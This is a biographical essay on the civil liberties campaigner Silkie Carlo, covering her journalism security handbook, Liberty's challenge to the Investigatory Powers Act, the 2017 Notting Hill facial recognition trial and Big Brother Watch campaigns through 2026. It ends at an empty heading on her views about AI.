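# Silkie Carlo: from digital security and Liberty to director of Big Brother Watch

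## Who Silkie Carlo is, and the early work in journalism and digital security

Silkie Carlo is a British civil liberties campaigner. Since January 2018 she has been the director of Big Brother Watch, a non-partisan UK group that campaigns for privacy and against state surveillance. She joined from Liberty, the country's oldest human rights organisation according to Big Brother Watch's *Our team*, where she worked on the bill that became the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Before either job, she wrote about whistleblowers, campaigned for them and taught journalists digital security.

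A few terms come up throughout her career. Bulk surveillance means collecting communications or data, or hacking devices, on a large scale without suspicion of each person affected. Bulk powers are the legal powers to do this. Live facial recognition (LFR) uses cameras to scan the faces of passers-by and immediately compares them with a watchlist, the set of face images the system searches for. In a judicial review, a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether its policy is wise.

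### Cambridge and the whistleblower articles

Carlo graduated from the University of Cambridge in 2012 in politics, psychology and sociology. Her research there examined whether anything could reverse system justification, people's tendency to defend the social order they live under even when it serves them badly. She used WikiLeaks, the publisher of leaked official documents, as the stimulus. The author note in the handbook by Carlo and Kamphuis (2014), *Information Security for Journalists*, describes this as the first research of its kind, but that is a self-description, and the note includes no result. The choice of stimulus shows that Carlo was interested in leaks before June 2013, when documents on mass surveillance from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), became public.

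According to the same note, Carlo has written features on whistleblowers for Vice since 2012. *Silkie Carlo*, the author page at Vice's technology site Motherboard, lists four articles. Three are about whistleblowers, the earliest from the summer of 2013, after the Snowden disclosures. The fourth is about an Italian diver's record of swimming sounds.

Carlo wrote Vice's *In the Whistleblower Chalet* from OHM2013, a hacker festival in the Netherlands that Elektor's *Integrity in Intelligence* (2013) covered on 2 August. She stayed alongside five former insiders: Ray McGovern of the CIA, Coleen Rowley of the FBI, Thomas Drake of the NSA, Jesselyn Radack of the US Justice Department and Annie Machon of MI5. They belonged to the Sam Adams Associates, who give a yearly award for integrity in intelligence work, and were planning how to get the next one, a 3D-printed candlestick holder, to Snowden.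 McGovern refused to call Snowden a hero because he thought heroes leave everyone else with nothing to do but applaud. Carlo disagreed, arguing that even if the public cannot copy what Snowden did, it can copy the character behind it, so hiding that character does harm. Her argument is close to the Cambridge question of what gets people to stop defending the system.

The second article, Vice's *Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden Criticize the "Decline" of US Democracy*, covers the award ceremony for Manning at the Oxford Union. The Sam Adams Associates for Integrity in Intelligence date Manning's acceptance statement to February 2014. Manning, a US Army soldier who had passed classified files to WikiLeaks, was serving a 35-year sentence, and a school friend read out the speech. Carlo wrote as an advocate, comparing Manning to a good Samaritan and quoting nobody from the US government.

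The third is closer to ordinary reporting, but it also contains the wildest claims. In January 2015 Carlo toured the former Stasi headquarters in Berlin with Drake and William Binney, once a technical director at the NSA. In Vice's *I Toured Stasi HQ with NSA Whistleblowers*, Binney describes ThinThread, a surveillance program he had designed to anonymise Americans' data, and the NSA's decision to drop it for a costlier one called Trailblazer. He also alleges that the September 11 attacks were "allowed to happen". Carlo put Binney's accusations to the NSA, whose spokespeople pointed to the public record and denied spying on ordinary people who pose no threat. The article also cites a 2004 Defense Department report that found Trailblazer poorly executed and too expensive, which supports Binney's complaint about waste but not his claim about the attacks. Vice later corrected two details, including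 the cost of Trailblazer.

### The Courage Foundation and CryptoParty

By July 2014 Carlo was also a campaigner at the Courage Foundation. Short biographies tend to describe this as working for Snowden's defence fund, which Courage officially ran alongside other cases. In *Sysadmins of the world unite*, a session at the 30C3 hacker congress in December 2013, a WikiLeaks speaker said that WikiLeaks had set up the Snowden fund as part of a wider fund for journalists' sources in trouble. According to the Wikipedia article *Sarah Harrison (journalist)*, the wider fund later became Courage. *Naomi Colvin*, the Elevate festival's biography of another Courage campaigner, mentions work in 2016 to stop the extradition of Lauri Love, a British student, to the United States.

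Big Brother Watch also says that Carlo advocated for Manning. She reported on whistleblowers and campaigned for them within the same couple of years, so the Vice articles are best read as a supporter's work.

Carlo also taught digital security during these years. The Centre for Investigative Journalism's *Silkie Carlo* describes her as an information security trainer and the organiser of Cryptoparty London. CryptoParties are informal public meetings where people learn to use encryption and other privacy tools. FreeTechBooks' *Silkie Carlo* says she trained journalists and lawyers at risk before she joined Liberty in November 2015. The usual starting date for her CryptoParties, 2013, is based on a Wikipedia article, *Silkie Carlo*, and if it is right, she was teaching encryption within months of learning it.

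### A handbook by a novice and an expert

The Centre for Investigative Journalism (CIJ), a British body that trains reporters, commissioned *Information Security for Journalists* under its director Gavin MacFadyen. It released the work in July 2014 under a licence that lets anyone share it free for non-commercial use. Carlo's co-author, Arjen Kamphuis, was the expert of the two. A former IT architect at IBM and co-founder of the technology firm Gendo, he had trained journalists, lawyers and whistleblowers since 2009.

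Carlo was Kamphuis's pupil, and she uses this as a selling point in her preface. Four weeks before the Snowden disclosures, she writes, she was "fairly computer illiterate" and could not manage basic tasks on a Mac. She was about to start an investigative project and wanted an encrypted email account, so Kamphuis talked her through it on the phone, though hardly anyone she wrote to used encryption. Then the Guardian began publishing Snowden's documents, and Carlo spent the next year studying under Kamphuis, which led to the handbook.

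Carlo was already interested in leaks and had an encrypted account before Snowden's disclosures, which turned her side interest into a profession. Thirteen months later, despite being a politics graduate with no technical background, she had co-written a security manual and was campaigning for Snowden's defence.

According to the preface, anyone patient can become an advanced user within months. Later, in October 2018, the CIJ itself held a symposium session, listed under Carlo's name, on whether such advice puts people at greater risk by leading them to rely on technology they do not fully understand.

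### Two kinds of threat

Carlo and Kamphuis divide the dangers into targeted and dragnet threats. A targeted threat comes from an adversary who has picked out a particular journalist or source. The adversary may be an intelligence agency, a corporation, a criminal group or a less advanced state. They mention allegations that Ethiopia launched remote attacks on journalists in US offices. They also note that the Mexican army spent $350 million on surveillance tools in 2011–2012, when nine journalists died in Mexico because of their work, but they do not show that the tools played any part in the deaths.

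Through dragnet surveillance, the NSA and its British counterpart GCHQ collect the communications of whole populations. The danger is what the handbook calls retroactive investigation. If a reporter becomes interesting to the state today, it may be able to reconstruct her daily activity over the past five years or more, even if she was never under suspicion during that time. The handbook already outlines Carlo's later objection to bulk powers.

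### Security from the hardware up

The handbook's main practical idea is that a computer is a stack of layers, and a weakness in a lower layer defeats the security of everything above it. Hardware sits at the bottom, then firmware (the software built into the hardware), then the operating system, then the programs. The handbook compares this to a house of cards. If a journalist encrypts every email but an intruder has planted a key logger that records her keystrokes, the intruder can read her messages and password as she types them, without breaking the encryption. Binney made a similar point to Carlo in Berlin when he said he used no encryption himself because the NSA could go after the recipient's computer instead.

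Chapter 1 therefore begins with buying a laptop, and matches the machine to the adversary:

| Risk level | Adversary | Recommended laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Dragnet surveillance, unskilled hackers, thieves | Any |
| Medium | Someone who targets the journalist with limited tools or money | One with a casing the owner can open, running an open source operating system |
| High | An intelligence agency that targets the journalist | The same, ideally made before 2009 |
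| Top | An intelligence agency in a focused operation, perhaps against the journalist's freedom or safety | Two such machines, one of which never goes online |

The year 2009 comes from a feature that Intel began building into its chipsets around 2006, which lets office technicians manage machines remotely and could let an intruder do the same. The handbook is wrong to say that all laptops made after 2008 have it, since some contain no Intel chipset. The rest of the chapter advises readers to buy the laptop in person, with cash, away from the usual shops, because agencies have intercepted deliveries to plant devices. It also advises them to unscrew the Wi-Fi card and cut the microphone wire.

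The handbook describes dragnet surveillance as a danger to democracy but puts it in the lowest row of the table, because the table ranks threats by how hard they are for one person to escape. A careful reader can avoid much of it with the right software. Most people never will, and a handbook can do little about that.

The other chapters build on this base. Chapter 2 explains how to protect the operating system. For high-risk work it recommends Tails, which runs from a USB stick, sends its traffic through the anonymising network Tor and by default leaves no trace on the computer. Chapter 3 covers protecting browsing habits and location, chapter 4 stored files, and chapter 5 the contents of email. Chapter 6 explains how to set up encrypted chat, with fresh keys for each conversation. Chapter 7 is mostly a warning about phones. The authors regard smartphones as impossible to secure and advise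 using cheap throwaway handsets.

Chapter 8, on passwords, adapts much of its text, with permission, from the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. A cracking program starts with about 1,000 common passwords and tries each with about 100 common endings. These 100,000 combinations are thought to catch roughly a quarter of all passwords, and trying them all takes about an eightieth of a second at the rate the handbook gives, eight million guesses a second.

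### The source who writes by email

The handbook's introduction opens with the case of a journalist who receives an anonymous email from someone who offers sensitive documents of international importance and needs the highest protection. Guidance on what the journalist should do is spread across the handbook's chapters.

Before a source emails her, the journalist publishes a public key, a long number that anyone can use to encrypt a message to her. The source encrypts the email with it, and only her matching private key can decrypt it. Encryption hides the text but not the addresses, the time or the subject line, so a source in real danger also writes from an anonymous account, through Tor or Tails. The two then check each other's keys through another channel, in case a third party has substituted its own, and can settle the remaining arrangements over encrypted chat.

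If the journalist and source can meet, the source hands over an encrypted USB stick, and everyone present seals their phone in a metal container, such as a biscuit tin. Otherwise, the source uploads an encrypted file with an unremarkable filename and sends the password separately. At the highest risk level, the journalist opens the documents only on the laptop that never goes online.

A source's first contact with a journalist is the weak point, because writing in plain text from a personal account leaves a record that nothing the journalist does later will remove. For the same reason, *Information Security for Journalists* urges newsrooms to prepare secure laptops in advance.

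### Later editions and readership

The handbook's software advice dates from 2014 and is too outdated to follow today. For encrypting files, it recommends TrueCrypt, which its developers had abandoned only weeks before the handbook was published. Carlo and Kamphuis report that the program's website had suddenly declared it unsafe, but they still recommend the previous version. They say that most experts trusted that version, and that the NSA would hardly want to scare users away from TrueCrypt if it had a secret way in. The second argument is weak because it addresses only the suspicion of an NSA backdoor, not the problem that nobody will fix the flaws in abandoned software.

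Version 1.3 of *Information Security for Journalists* (Carlo and Kamphuis, 2016) came out in May 2016 and replaced TrueCrypt with VeraCrypt. The first edition advised against using Macs for serious work, but the later one says they have a useful firmware lock. Throwaway phones were once described as "the only serious solution", but the new edition warns that agencies look for them in bulk data. It also warns that encryption may be illegal or need a licence in several countries, and adds seven questions to help readers work out who might attack them and how. This leaves more of the judgement to the reader, which seems wise in a field where printed advice goes out of date so quickly.

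It is hard to establish how many people used the handbook. Big Brother Watch reports over 300,000 downloads and four translations, but it is Carlo's employer and does not say who counted. The 2016 edition announced translations into six named languages and others. Because the licence allows free copying, many websites host versions, so any count could be too high or too low. *Centre for Investigative Journalism*, a notice from Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, is one sign that the handbook reached people beyond the CIJ's own trainees.

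The biggest change in 2016 was to Carlo's preface, which drops the story of the computer novice and deals mostly with what British authorities had been doing. Citing the official watchdog for intercepted communications, Carlo writes that UK police had spied on over 100 journalists and over 240 sources between 2011 and 2014. The first edition had described dragnet surveillance by the NSA and GCHQ, while the new preface describes local police forces using stored communications data to find reporters' sources. She mainly criticises the Investigatory Powers Bill, which was then before Parliament. The book's biographical note lists her as a policy officer at Liberty.

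## Liberty: the Investigatory Powers Act and the 2017 carnival trial

Carlo joined Liberty in November 2015, the month the government published its draft Investigatory Powers Bill. A June 2016 briefing by Liberty (2016) lists her as Policy Officer (Technology & Surveillance). The rest of the policy team were director Bella Sankey, policy officers Rachel Robinson and Sara Ogilvie, and assistant Sam Hawke. Liberty did not name individual authors in its briefings on the bill. Given her job, Carlo probably contributed to the technical passages, but the arguments are the organisation's and not hers alone.

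Carlo was still a policy officer when Liberty took the government to court in February 2017. After that August's carnival, Sky News' *Police facial recognition trial led to 'erroneous arrest'* (2017) used a similar title for her. Later biographies give her last post at Liberty as Senior Advocacy Officer, so she was probably promoted in her final months there.

### What the Act allows

Parliament passed the Investigatory Powers Act in November 2016. Under bulk interception, GCHQ takes traffic from fibre-optic cables and other channels, filters it and stores what remains. Bulk equipment interference is the official name for mass hacking. Agencies can also obtain bulk communications data, which shows who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. They can hold bulk personal datasets, such as travel records, mostly about people of no interest to them. The government can also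 order internet companies to log the sites and apps their customers use. According to *The People vs the Snoopers' Charter* (2017), Liberty's fundraising page for its court case, 48 public bodies, including the Department for Work and Pensions, could see sensitive personal details under the Act.

The agencies were already doing much of this before the Act. Officials first acknowledged bulk interception and bulk datasets in March 2015, as Liberty (2016) noted in a July submission on the bill. They acknowledged the other two bulk powers that November and revealed that the agencies had been collecting the whole population's communications data since 2005. Supporters of the bill could therefore present it as putting secret practices on a clear legal footing. Liberty replied that the agencies had taken these powers without Parliament's consent, and that Parliament did not have to approve them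 afterwards.

In its June briefing to the House of Lords, Liberty said it wanted a new surveillance law and supported targeted powers. It asked peers to limit surveillance to clearly defined targets reasonably suspected of involvement in a serious crime. It wanted judges to authorise warrants without a minister deciding first, and the authorities to notify people after watching them, unless this harmed the public interest. Liberty also asked for protection for encryption and confidential correspondence, and for audit trails when agencies hack devices.

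These safeguards would have ruled out bulk powers, because nobody can have reasonable suspicion about everyone whose emails pass through a cable. Liberty asked Parliament to drop the powers and argued that this would make people safer. It cited the 2013 murder of the soldier Lee Rigby. The agencies already knew of both killers, but they had left phone records unchecked and taken a long time to authorise surveillance of one of the men. The case is good evidence that agencies neglect leads they already have, but weaker evidence about bulk data, which the government wanted mainly for finding people it had never heard of.

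### The 2016 review of bulk powers

After pressure from opposition parties and campaigners, the government asked David Anderson QC, its independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, to examine the case for the bulk powers. Liberty's July submission to him dealt mostly with interception and argued that the filter determines whether collection is targeted. GCHQ extracts a signal from a cable, filters it, stores what passes through, and searches the store. If the filter keeps only calls from a suspect's number, the collection is targeted, even though the equipment briefly handles everyone's traffic. GCHQ's Tempora programme filtered out only bulky material such as film streaming. It kept the content of everything else for three days and the data about it for up to 30 days, so it stored billions of communications from people under no suspicion.

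One argument for the bigger store of data is that it lets analysts look up a new suspect's past. Carlo and Kamphuis had warned journalists about this kind of retroactive investigation. Liberty answered that phone companies, email providers and the suspect's own devices hold much of the same history, which agencies could request or, in extreme cases, get by hacking the device. To find unknown associates, Liberty proposed an algorithm that would detect when two suspects shared a contact and start storing that contact's data too, under rules a judge could approve in advance.

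Liberty supported this with official findings from abroad. A US oversight board found no counterterrorism investigation whose outcome had depended on the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. In 2014, Denmark stopped requiring internet companies to log their customers' sessions, after years in which the logs had played a minimal part in only one case. Both findings count against storing everyone's domestic records. They matter less for intercepting foreign communications because, as Liberty acknowledged, a British agency cannot always get what it needs from an overseas provider.

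Anderson reported in August 2016 that there was an operational case for the bulk powers. Liberty (2016) published a reply the same month, which quotes his findings and answers them power by power:

| Power | Anderson's finding | Liberty's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk interception | "Vital utility" | He did not consider filtering cable traffic by target before storage |
| Bulk acquisition of communications data | "Crucial in a variety of fields" | Nobody had worked out what targeted methods would cost |
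| Bulk hacking | Could in future bring useful results that other methods cannot | The evidence was hypothetical, and the power is for cases where nobody can judge the intrusion beforehand |
| Bulk personal datasets | "Great utility" | MI6 did not claim that it needed them to do its work |

Liberty's main complaint was that Anderson had assessed how useful the powers were, rather than whether they were strictly necessary, as human rights law requires. The security minister, John Hayes, had assured Keir Starmer, then a Labour home affairs spokesman, in writing that the review would address necessity. The terms of reference came out a day later without the word "necessary", and Anderson wrote in a footnote that he had avoided saying whether the powers met that test. Liberty also objected that he had only two months, and that two of his three advisers had held senior posts at GCHQ and the National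 Crime Agency.

Still, Anderson did consider alternatives, which is a large part of any test of necessity. He accepted that they would sometimes be available, but thought many substitutes for bulk datasets would be slower, less comprehensive or more intrusive. Liberty's own plan for interception has a similar problem, since it relies on hacking suspects' devices when providers do not cooperate.

Anderson's remit did not cover the logs of people's internet use. Liberty wanted them removed from the bill, but Parliament kept them along with the bulk powers.

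The government also argued more generally that nobody can know, when data is collected, which piece will turn out to matter. Its example was a previously unknown person whom analysts had found in contact with an Islamic State extremist in Syria. Liberty replied that intercepting only the extremist's communications would have led to the same person. That seems right, but it does not cover cases where the agencies have no known extremist to start from.

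The Act also requires an independent Judicial Commissioner to approve certain warrants in advance, and it limits the purposes for which agencies may examine data (Court of Appeal, 2023). The Home Secretary called the oversight "world leading", but Liberty called the safeguards half-hearted and took the dispute to court.

### A case in Liberty's name

On 20 December 2016 Liberty sent the government a letter before action, the formal warning that precedes a lawsuit. In January it asked the public for £10,000 and raised more than £50,000 in less than a week. Liberty's fundraising page shows a final total of £53,313 from 1,861 pledges. The solicitors, Bhatt Murphy, and the barristers worked on conditional fees, so the money was meant to cover the government's costs if Liberty lost and had to pay them. Liberty issued the claim on 28 February 2017 and announced on 30 June that the High Court had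 given it permission to proceed.

Carlo helped to launch this challenge. Later biographies say she "launched" it, but the claimant was Liberty, under its formal name, the National Council for Civil Liberties. Carlo spoke publicly for Liberty on the day, and in the press release by Liberty (2017) she called the claim a first step towards getting rid of the most intrusive surveillance regime in any democracy. Liberty's *Legal challenge*, its page of court papers, includes a witness statement by Carlo, alongside two from the advocacy director, Corey Stoughton, and one from Colin Passmore. A second set of papers, from the human rights stage of the case, has other witnesses and nothing from Carlo.

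She had moved to Big Brother Watch before any of the judgments. The first came on 27 April 2018, when the High Court found part of the Act incompatible with EU law and gave ministers until November to change it. Stoughton told donors that the government was breaking the law by forcing companies to store everyone's records and letting dozens of bodies see them without independent oversight. Liberty later gave a narrower account, in which the fault lay in how state agencies could get access to the stored data. The government amended the Act but kept the power to make companies retain records.

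The larger part of the challenge failed on 29 July 2019, when Lord Justice Singh and Mr Justice Holgate, who had also given the 2018 ruling, held that the bulk powers were compatible with the rights to privacy and free expression. 11KBW, the chambers of a barrister who acted for the government, described this as a rejection of Liberty's whole human rights claim. Liberty had more success in June 2022, when the same judges ruled on the remaining EU law points. They decided that MI5, MI6 and GCHQ must get independent approval before obtaining people's communications data for criminal investigations, according to Computer Weekly's *Intelligence agencies need independent authorisation to access telecoms data say judges*.

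Liberty appealed against the parts it had lost, and the Court of Appeal heard them all together in May 2023. By then the European Court of Human Rights had ruled on the older surveillance law in *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom*, a case named after Carlo's new employer. Liberty argued that the 2016 Act fell short of the standards in that judgment.

On 4 August 2023 the Court of Appeal mostly disagreed. It found one breach of the right to private life, because the safeguards for passing data from bulk personal datasets to foreign authorities did not appear in any law, code or public document. It also sent back to the lower court the question of whether the rules for bulk hacking do enough to protect journalists' sources. The National Union of Journalists had intervened in the case, and protecting sources had also been a concern in Carlo's handbook. After more than six years, Liberty had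 won limits on how agencies get access to data and share it, but every bulk power remained in force.

### Notting Hill, August 2017

While the case was waiting for its first hearing, Carlo worked on another kind of mass surveillance, LFR, which London's Metropolitan Police planned to test at the Notting Hill Carnival for the second year running. On 16 August a coalition that included Liberty, Privacy International, StopWatch and Black Lives Matter wrote to the force's commissioner, Cressida Dick, asking her to cancel the trial. According to Liberty's *Coalition group slams Met's plan to use facial rec* (2017), the coalition objected that no law governed the technology, nobody independent oversaw it, and it might be less accurate for women and black people. On the last point the coalition cited a US government audit which found that the FBI's software got almost 15 per cent of its identifications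 wrong.

The police went ahead with the trial, and the officers in charge agreed to Carlo's request that Liberty be allowed to watch. Her account for Liberty, which the website TruePublica republished on 4 September, is hostile and detailed. *Lifting The Lid On The Met’s Notting Hill Facial Recognition Operation* (Carlo, 2017) describes a van behind corrugated iron, with two cameras pointing at a main route into the carnival. The watchlist held more than 500 images of people banned from attending and people the police wanted to arrest, for anything from sexual assault to unpaid fines.

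On the Monday, Carlo watched the screen for less than ten minutes with Carson Arthur of StopWatch. The system gave two alerts in that time, and both matched a woman in the crowd with a wanted man. The officers dismissed them at once and said they always made their own check before stopping anyone. When Carlo asked about the day before, they told her there had been about 35 false matches and that officers had stopped at least five of the people matched. Sky News confirmed through other sources that officers had approached five people, who proved their identity with documents.

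News reports soon gave 35 as the number of false matches for the whole carnival, but that figure covers only the Sunday. A later table by Big Brother Watch (2023) gives 95 false matches and one correct match for the full deployment. It dates the deployment to Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 August, which cannot be complete if Carlo was watching on the Monday. Neither source gives the number of faces scanned. Carlo wrote of "the biometric surveillance of two million carnival-goers", but two cameras on one route are very unlikely to have scanned that many people.

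The single correct match led to a dispute. According to Carlo, the officers told her "quite jubilantly" that the system had picked out a person with an arrest warrant for a rioting offence, and that they had made the arrest. But the watchlist was out of date. Police had already arrested this person between compiling the list and the carnival, so they had to let the person go. When Arthur asked what success would look like, the project leader replied that they had already had a success, because there had been a positive match.

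The Met denied that there had been an arrest. It told Sky News that officers would have stopped the person, explained why, and learned by radio that the matter had already been dealt with. By "arrested" the force meant taking someone to a police station for questioning, but under English law an arrest can take place without a trip to the station. Identity Week reports a similar police statement that one person had been "identified" and "spoken to". Carlo did not see the encounter and relied on what the project leaders told her, so either version could be right. Both sides agree that the police no longer needed to find the one person the system successfully identified.

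The officers' answers on bias are harder to excuse. Carlo reports that they did not plan any independent tests of whether the software made more mistakes with black faces, and had not asked the supplier if it had run any. They also did not know the ethnicity, age or sex of the people on their own watchlist. Without this information, the police could not have found out whether the trial was treating groups differently at an event that celebrates Caribbean culture.

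On 23 August, before the carnival began, Paul Wiles, the government's independent Biometrics Commissioner, published *Metropolitan Police’s use of Facial Recognition Technology at the Notting Hill Carnival*. He wrote that the technology could become a really useful tool against crime, "but we are not there yet". Earlier tests in crowds had gone badly, so he accepted the case for a trial, provided the police evaluated it properly and published the results. He considered the use of facial images in public places very intrusive and wanted Parliament, not the police, to decide whether the benefit justified the intrusion.

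Carlo shared his worry about the missing law and the poor results, but she did not want a better trial. She thought removing the errors and biases "would only sharpen a blunt instrument". A national network of accurate cameras could give the state a record of where everyone goes, when and with whom, which she believed had no place in a democracy.

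## Director of Big Brother Watch: appointment, campaigns and public profile

On 15 December 2017, Big Brother Watch announced that Carlo would become its director in January. Renate Samson, the chief executive, was leaving after three years. The group's chair, Heather Brooke, praised Carlo's "expertise and calm leadership" (Big Brother Watch, 2017). Carlo said that new technology increasingly threatened both private life and free expression, and the group has since devoted a good part of its campaigning to speech.

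Matthew Elliott, who also ran the TaxPayers' Alliance and later the Vote Leave campaign for Brexit, founded Big Brother Watch in 2009, when Carlo had not yet graduated. Speaker pages at IAI, a London events organisation, and its festival HowTheLightGetsIn wrongly call her the group's "founding director", though a newer festival page is correct.

Carlo also inherited the group's best-known court case. In 2013, after the Snowden disclosures, Big Brother Watch, two other organisations and a German campaigner took the UK to the European Court of Human Rights over the law then governing bulk interception. The court found violations in September 2018. In May 2021 its Grand Chamber accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk, but it also held that the UK had breached the rights to privacy and free expression, partly because nobody independent of the government approved the warrants.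 Carlo, who was writing about whistleblowers for Vice when the case began, was director for both rulings.

### Staff, board and an interim director

Big Brother Watch usually starts with an investigation, then takes the findings to newspapers, MPs and the public, and sometimes to court. It has a staff of seven, including Carlo, and about five volunteers at a time. Jake Hurfurt, a former national newspaper journalist, runs the investigations, and Jack Coulson, who once led the staff of a party whips' office, runs the lobbying. The two legal and policy officers are Jasleen Chaggar, who works mainly on facial recognition and data rights, and Maya Thomas, who works mainly on free speech.

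According to Big Brother Watch, the chair of its board is Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat peer who helped stop a surveillance bill in 2012–13. The board also includes the Conservative MP Sir David Davis, the barrister Julianne Morrison and Al Ghaff, a former chief operating officer of the Open Rights Group who has also worked for the Liberal Democrats. The board is cross-party but has no Labour politician.

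Rebecca Vincent ran the group for part of 2025. She had previously been director of campaigns at Reporters Without Borders, according to IAI's *Rebecca Vincent*. She was interim director by 18 July, when Big Brother Watch (2025) quoted her on police plans for that year's carnival. Carlo was back by 29 October, when she gave evidence as director to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025).

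### Covid passes

In early 2021, ministers were considering whether to make people prove their Covid status to enter some venues. By February, Big Brother Watch was publishing articles against vaccine passports. Cunliffe (2021) interviewed Carlo about the passports that April for the New Statesman article *Big Brother Watch’s Silkie Carlo*.

Carlo worried about discrimination, data breaches and Britain becoming a "papers-carrying country", but was more concerned about how the government might extend the passes. There was already talk of linking them to facial recognition. A camera could then call up whatever information officials or companies held on a person, and "you can't take your face off". She also expected emergency measures to outlast the emergency, as counterterrorism powers had after 2001. She borrowed Snowden's phrase "turnkey tyranny" for a system that seems harmless until the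 government or the circumstances change.

England had no national scheme for venues yet, so most of these arguments relied on precedent. The case for passes was that they might let venues reopen with less risk of infection, and Cunliffe accepted that governments had to take radical action to save lives. Carlo doubted that public health required passes. But her main objection would apply even to passes that worked, so it doesn't help in deciding how many lives saved would justify them.

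She refused to tell Cunliffe whether she would take the vaccine herself. She said she did not want disclosure to become a "purity test", and that her refusal had nothing to do with opposing vaccination.

Big Brother Watch organised demonstrations, as well as boycotts of companies that required Covid passes. In December 2021 Boris Johnson's government made passes compulsory for nightclubs and large events in England, accepting a recent negative test as an alternative to vaccination. Nearly 100 Conservative MPs voted against the measure, the largest rebellion of his premiership, but it passed with Labour's support. The government dropped it about six weeks later.

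Big Brother Watch's campaign page *Save Free Speech* counts this among the group's greatest successes. The campaign may well have encouraged the rebels, but ministers said they were ending the rule because the Omicron wave had peaked. The permanent system that Carlo feared did not follow. Her supporters can credit the resistance for this, while her critics can say that her prediction was wrong.

### The monitoring of lockdown critics

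During the pandemic, government units searched social media for false claims about Covid. Big Brother Watch's investigation *Ministry of Truth*, published in January 2023, argued that the units had also monitored ordinary critics of government policy and opposition politicians. The organisation's *Britain's Free Speech Problem* (2026) updates the findings.

The investigation covered the Cabinet Office's Rapid Response Unit, the culture department's Counter Disinformation Unit, and the analysts from the Army's 77th Brigade and the Royal Air Force who supported them. They followed topics including Brexit and the monarchy as well as Covid. The Counter Disinformation Unit tracked and reported on people's posts, and flagged some to social media companies, whose moderators it could contact directly. The companies decided what to do, and during the pandemic they removed about 90 per cent of what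 the unit flagged.

Big Brother Watch got much of this through freedom of information requests. It also used subject access requests, which let people demand the data an organisation holds about them, to obtain material that the other route had not produced. The government released the number of flagged posts only after the Information Commissioner ordered it to:

| Year | Posts flagged | What else happened |
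|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 779 | Pandemic begins |
| 2021 | 785 | Pandemic continues |
| 2022 | 363 | The unit learns of the investigation |
| 2023 | 35 | *Ministry of Truth* comes out; the unit gets a new name |
| 2024 | 180 | First full year under the new name |
| 2025 | 49 | |

Big Brother Watch links the 95 per cent fall in the unit's flagging between 2021 and 2023 to its own work. More than half of that fall came in 2022, before the group had published anything about the unit. The unit knew by then that someone was looking into it, but England's Covid restrictions also ended early that year, which would probably have reduced the flagging anyway.

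Other results are easier to trace to the campaign. The unit, now called the National Security Online Information Team, no longer records names or usernames in its reports. It is also not allowed to flag posts by politicians, political parties or journalists, though it can still flag anyone else's.

Ministers say that the team exists to analyse how foreign states manipulate online debate, and that revealing its topics would endanger national security. Big Brother Watch accepts that foreign disinformation is a serious threat. But the team's internal policy, which Big Brother Watch obtained, hardly mentions national security and requires staff to flag content they consider harmful or an "emerging threat". The policy is good evidence that the team's remit is wider than ministers suggest. It is less clear that the flagging amounted to censorship, because the 90 per cent removal rate could mean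 that companies deferred to the government or that most of the posts broke the companies' rules.

Parliament's intelligence committee asked to oversee the unit, and in 2025 the Commons science committee wanted a law to define the unit's remit. The government has agreed to neither.

### The 2026 free speech campaign

In September 2026 Big Brother Watch wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to order an independent review of the laws that affect free speech. It published *Britain's Free Speech Problem*, put up posters in London Underground stations and started a petition. The Free Speech Union and Index on Censorship backed the letter, according to Big Brother Watch's *Campaigners urge Burnham to review UK’s “anti free speech laws”* (2026).

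One advertised finding was that government flags to social media companies were "rising again". They rose in 2024, but the group's own figure for 2025 is 73 per cent lower than the year before.

Police forces disclosed 62,199 arrests for communications offences from 2021 to 2025, the figure that drew the most attention. The true total is higher because up to nine of the 45 forces gave incomplete figures or none, and the group estimates it at about 73,000. Prosecutors brought about 18,500 charges. Courts in England and Wales convicted 12,292 people, but this figure is not directly comparable with the arrests because it excludes Scotland and Northern Ireland.

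Carlo said in the press release that police were arresting thousands of people for "non-violent protest, controversial speech and online jokes". The arrest total cannot show how many people were arrested for these reasons. The offences include sending menacing messages and persistently using a network to cause someone distress, so some of these arrests were for threats or harassment. Big Brother Watch also claimed in the press release that some forces made "thousands of unnecessary arrests". The figures do not establish that, and in the report Big Brother Watch says only that they raise questions.

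The differences between forces are more informative. Cumbria made 25.7 arrests per 10,000 residents over the five years, while neighbouring Northumbria made 1.9 and Staffordshire 0.6. People in Cumbria are unlikely to send 14 times as many criminal messages as people in Northumbria. Some forces may record offences differently or interview more suspects without arresting them, but even then the decision to arrest depends heavily on where someone lives. The data also contain errors. The report gives Merseyside's arrest rate as 25.4 in a table and 5.4 in the text. The lower number is probably right, since Merseyside is missing from the list of the five highest rates.

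The group also objects to the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires platforms to keep certain material from children. Its researchers looked at eight Reddit communities and found age checks on threads about 1970s punk bands, a paper cut and how to support a friend with prostate cancer. Reddit had reused its existing labels for adult content, which cover far more than the law requires. Big Brother Watch admits that Reddit's labelling can be criticised, but blames the Act because heavy penalties make it safer for a company to block too much.

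The government insists the measures are necessary to protect children, according to News Sniffer's *Over 400,000 demand end to new UK internet rules*. Nadine Dorries, who took the bill through the Commons as culture secretary, makes the same case in her foreword to the report, writing that parents overwhelmingly demanded action against grooming, pornography and material about suicide. Yet she thinks MPs loaded the bill with pet projects until it protected neither children nor free speech, and she supports the review. Her support is a coup for the campaign, though by then she had left the Conservatives for Reform UK. Overblocked Reddit threads show a drawback of the Act, but a review would also have to measure how much harm to children the Act has prevented.

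The protest cases include some of the campaign's best evidence, because Thames Valley Police admitted that one of the arrests was unlawful. Officers had arrested Symon Hill in Oxford in 2022 after he shouted "who elected him?" at the proclamation of King Charles III. The force later paid him £2,500.

As evidence of public support, Big Brother Watch's *New polling highlights UK’s “censorship crisis”* (2026) cites YouGov surveys that the group commissioned. Fewer restrictions on speech was the most popular position among the public, though not necessarily a majority one. Among MPs who gave an opinion on the Online Safety Act, 67 per cent wanted to reform or replace it. According to EFF, a US digital rights organisation, more than 550,000 people had signed a petition to repeal or reform the Act by December 2025.

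The campaign has not yet won its review. About two weeks after the launch, Big Brother Watch responded to a government announcement of a new National Centre for Information Defence.

### Carlo's views on AI

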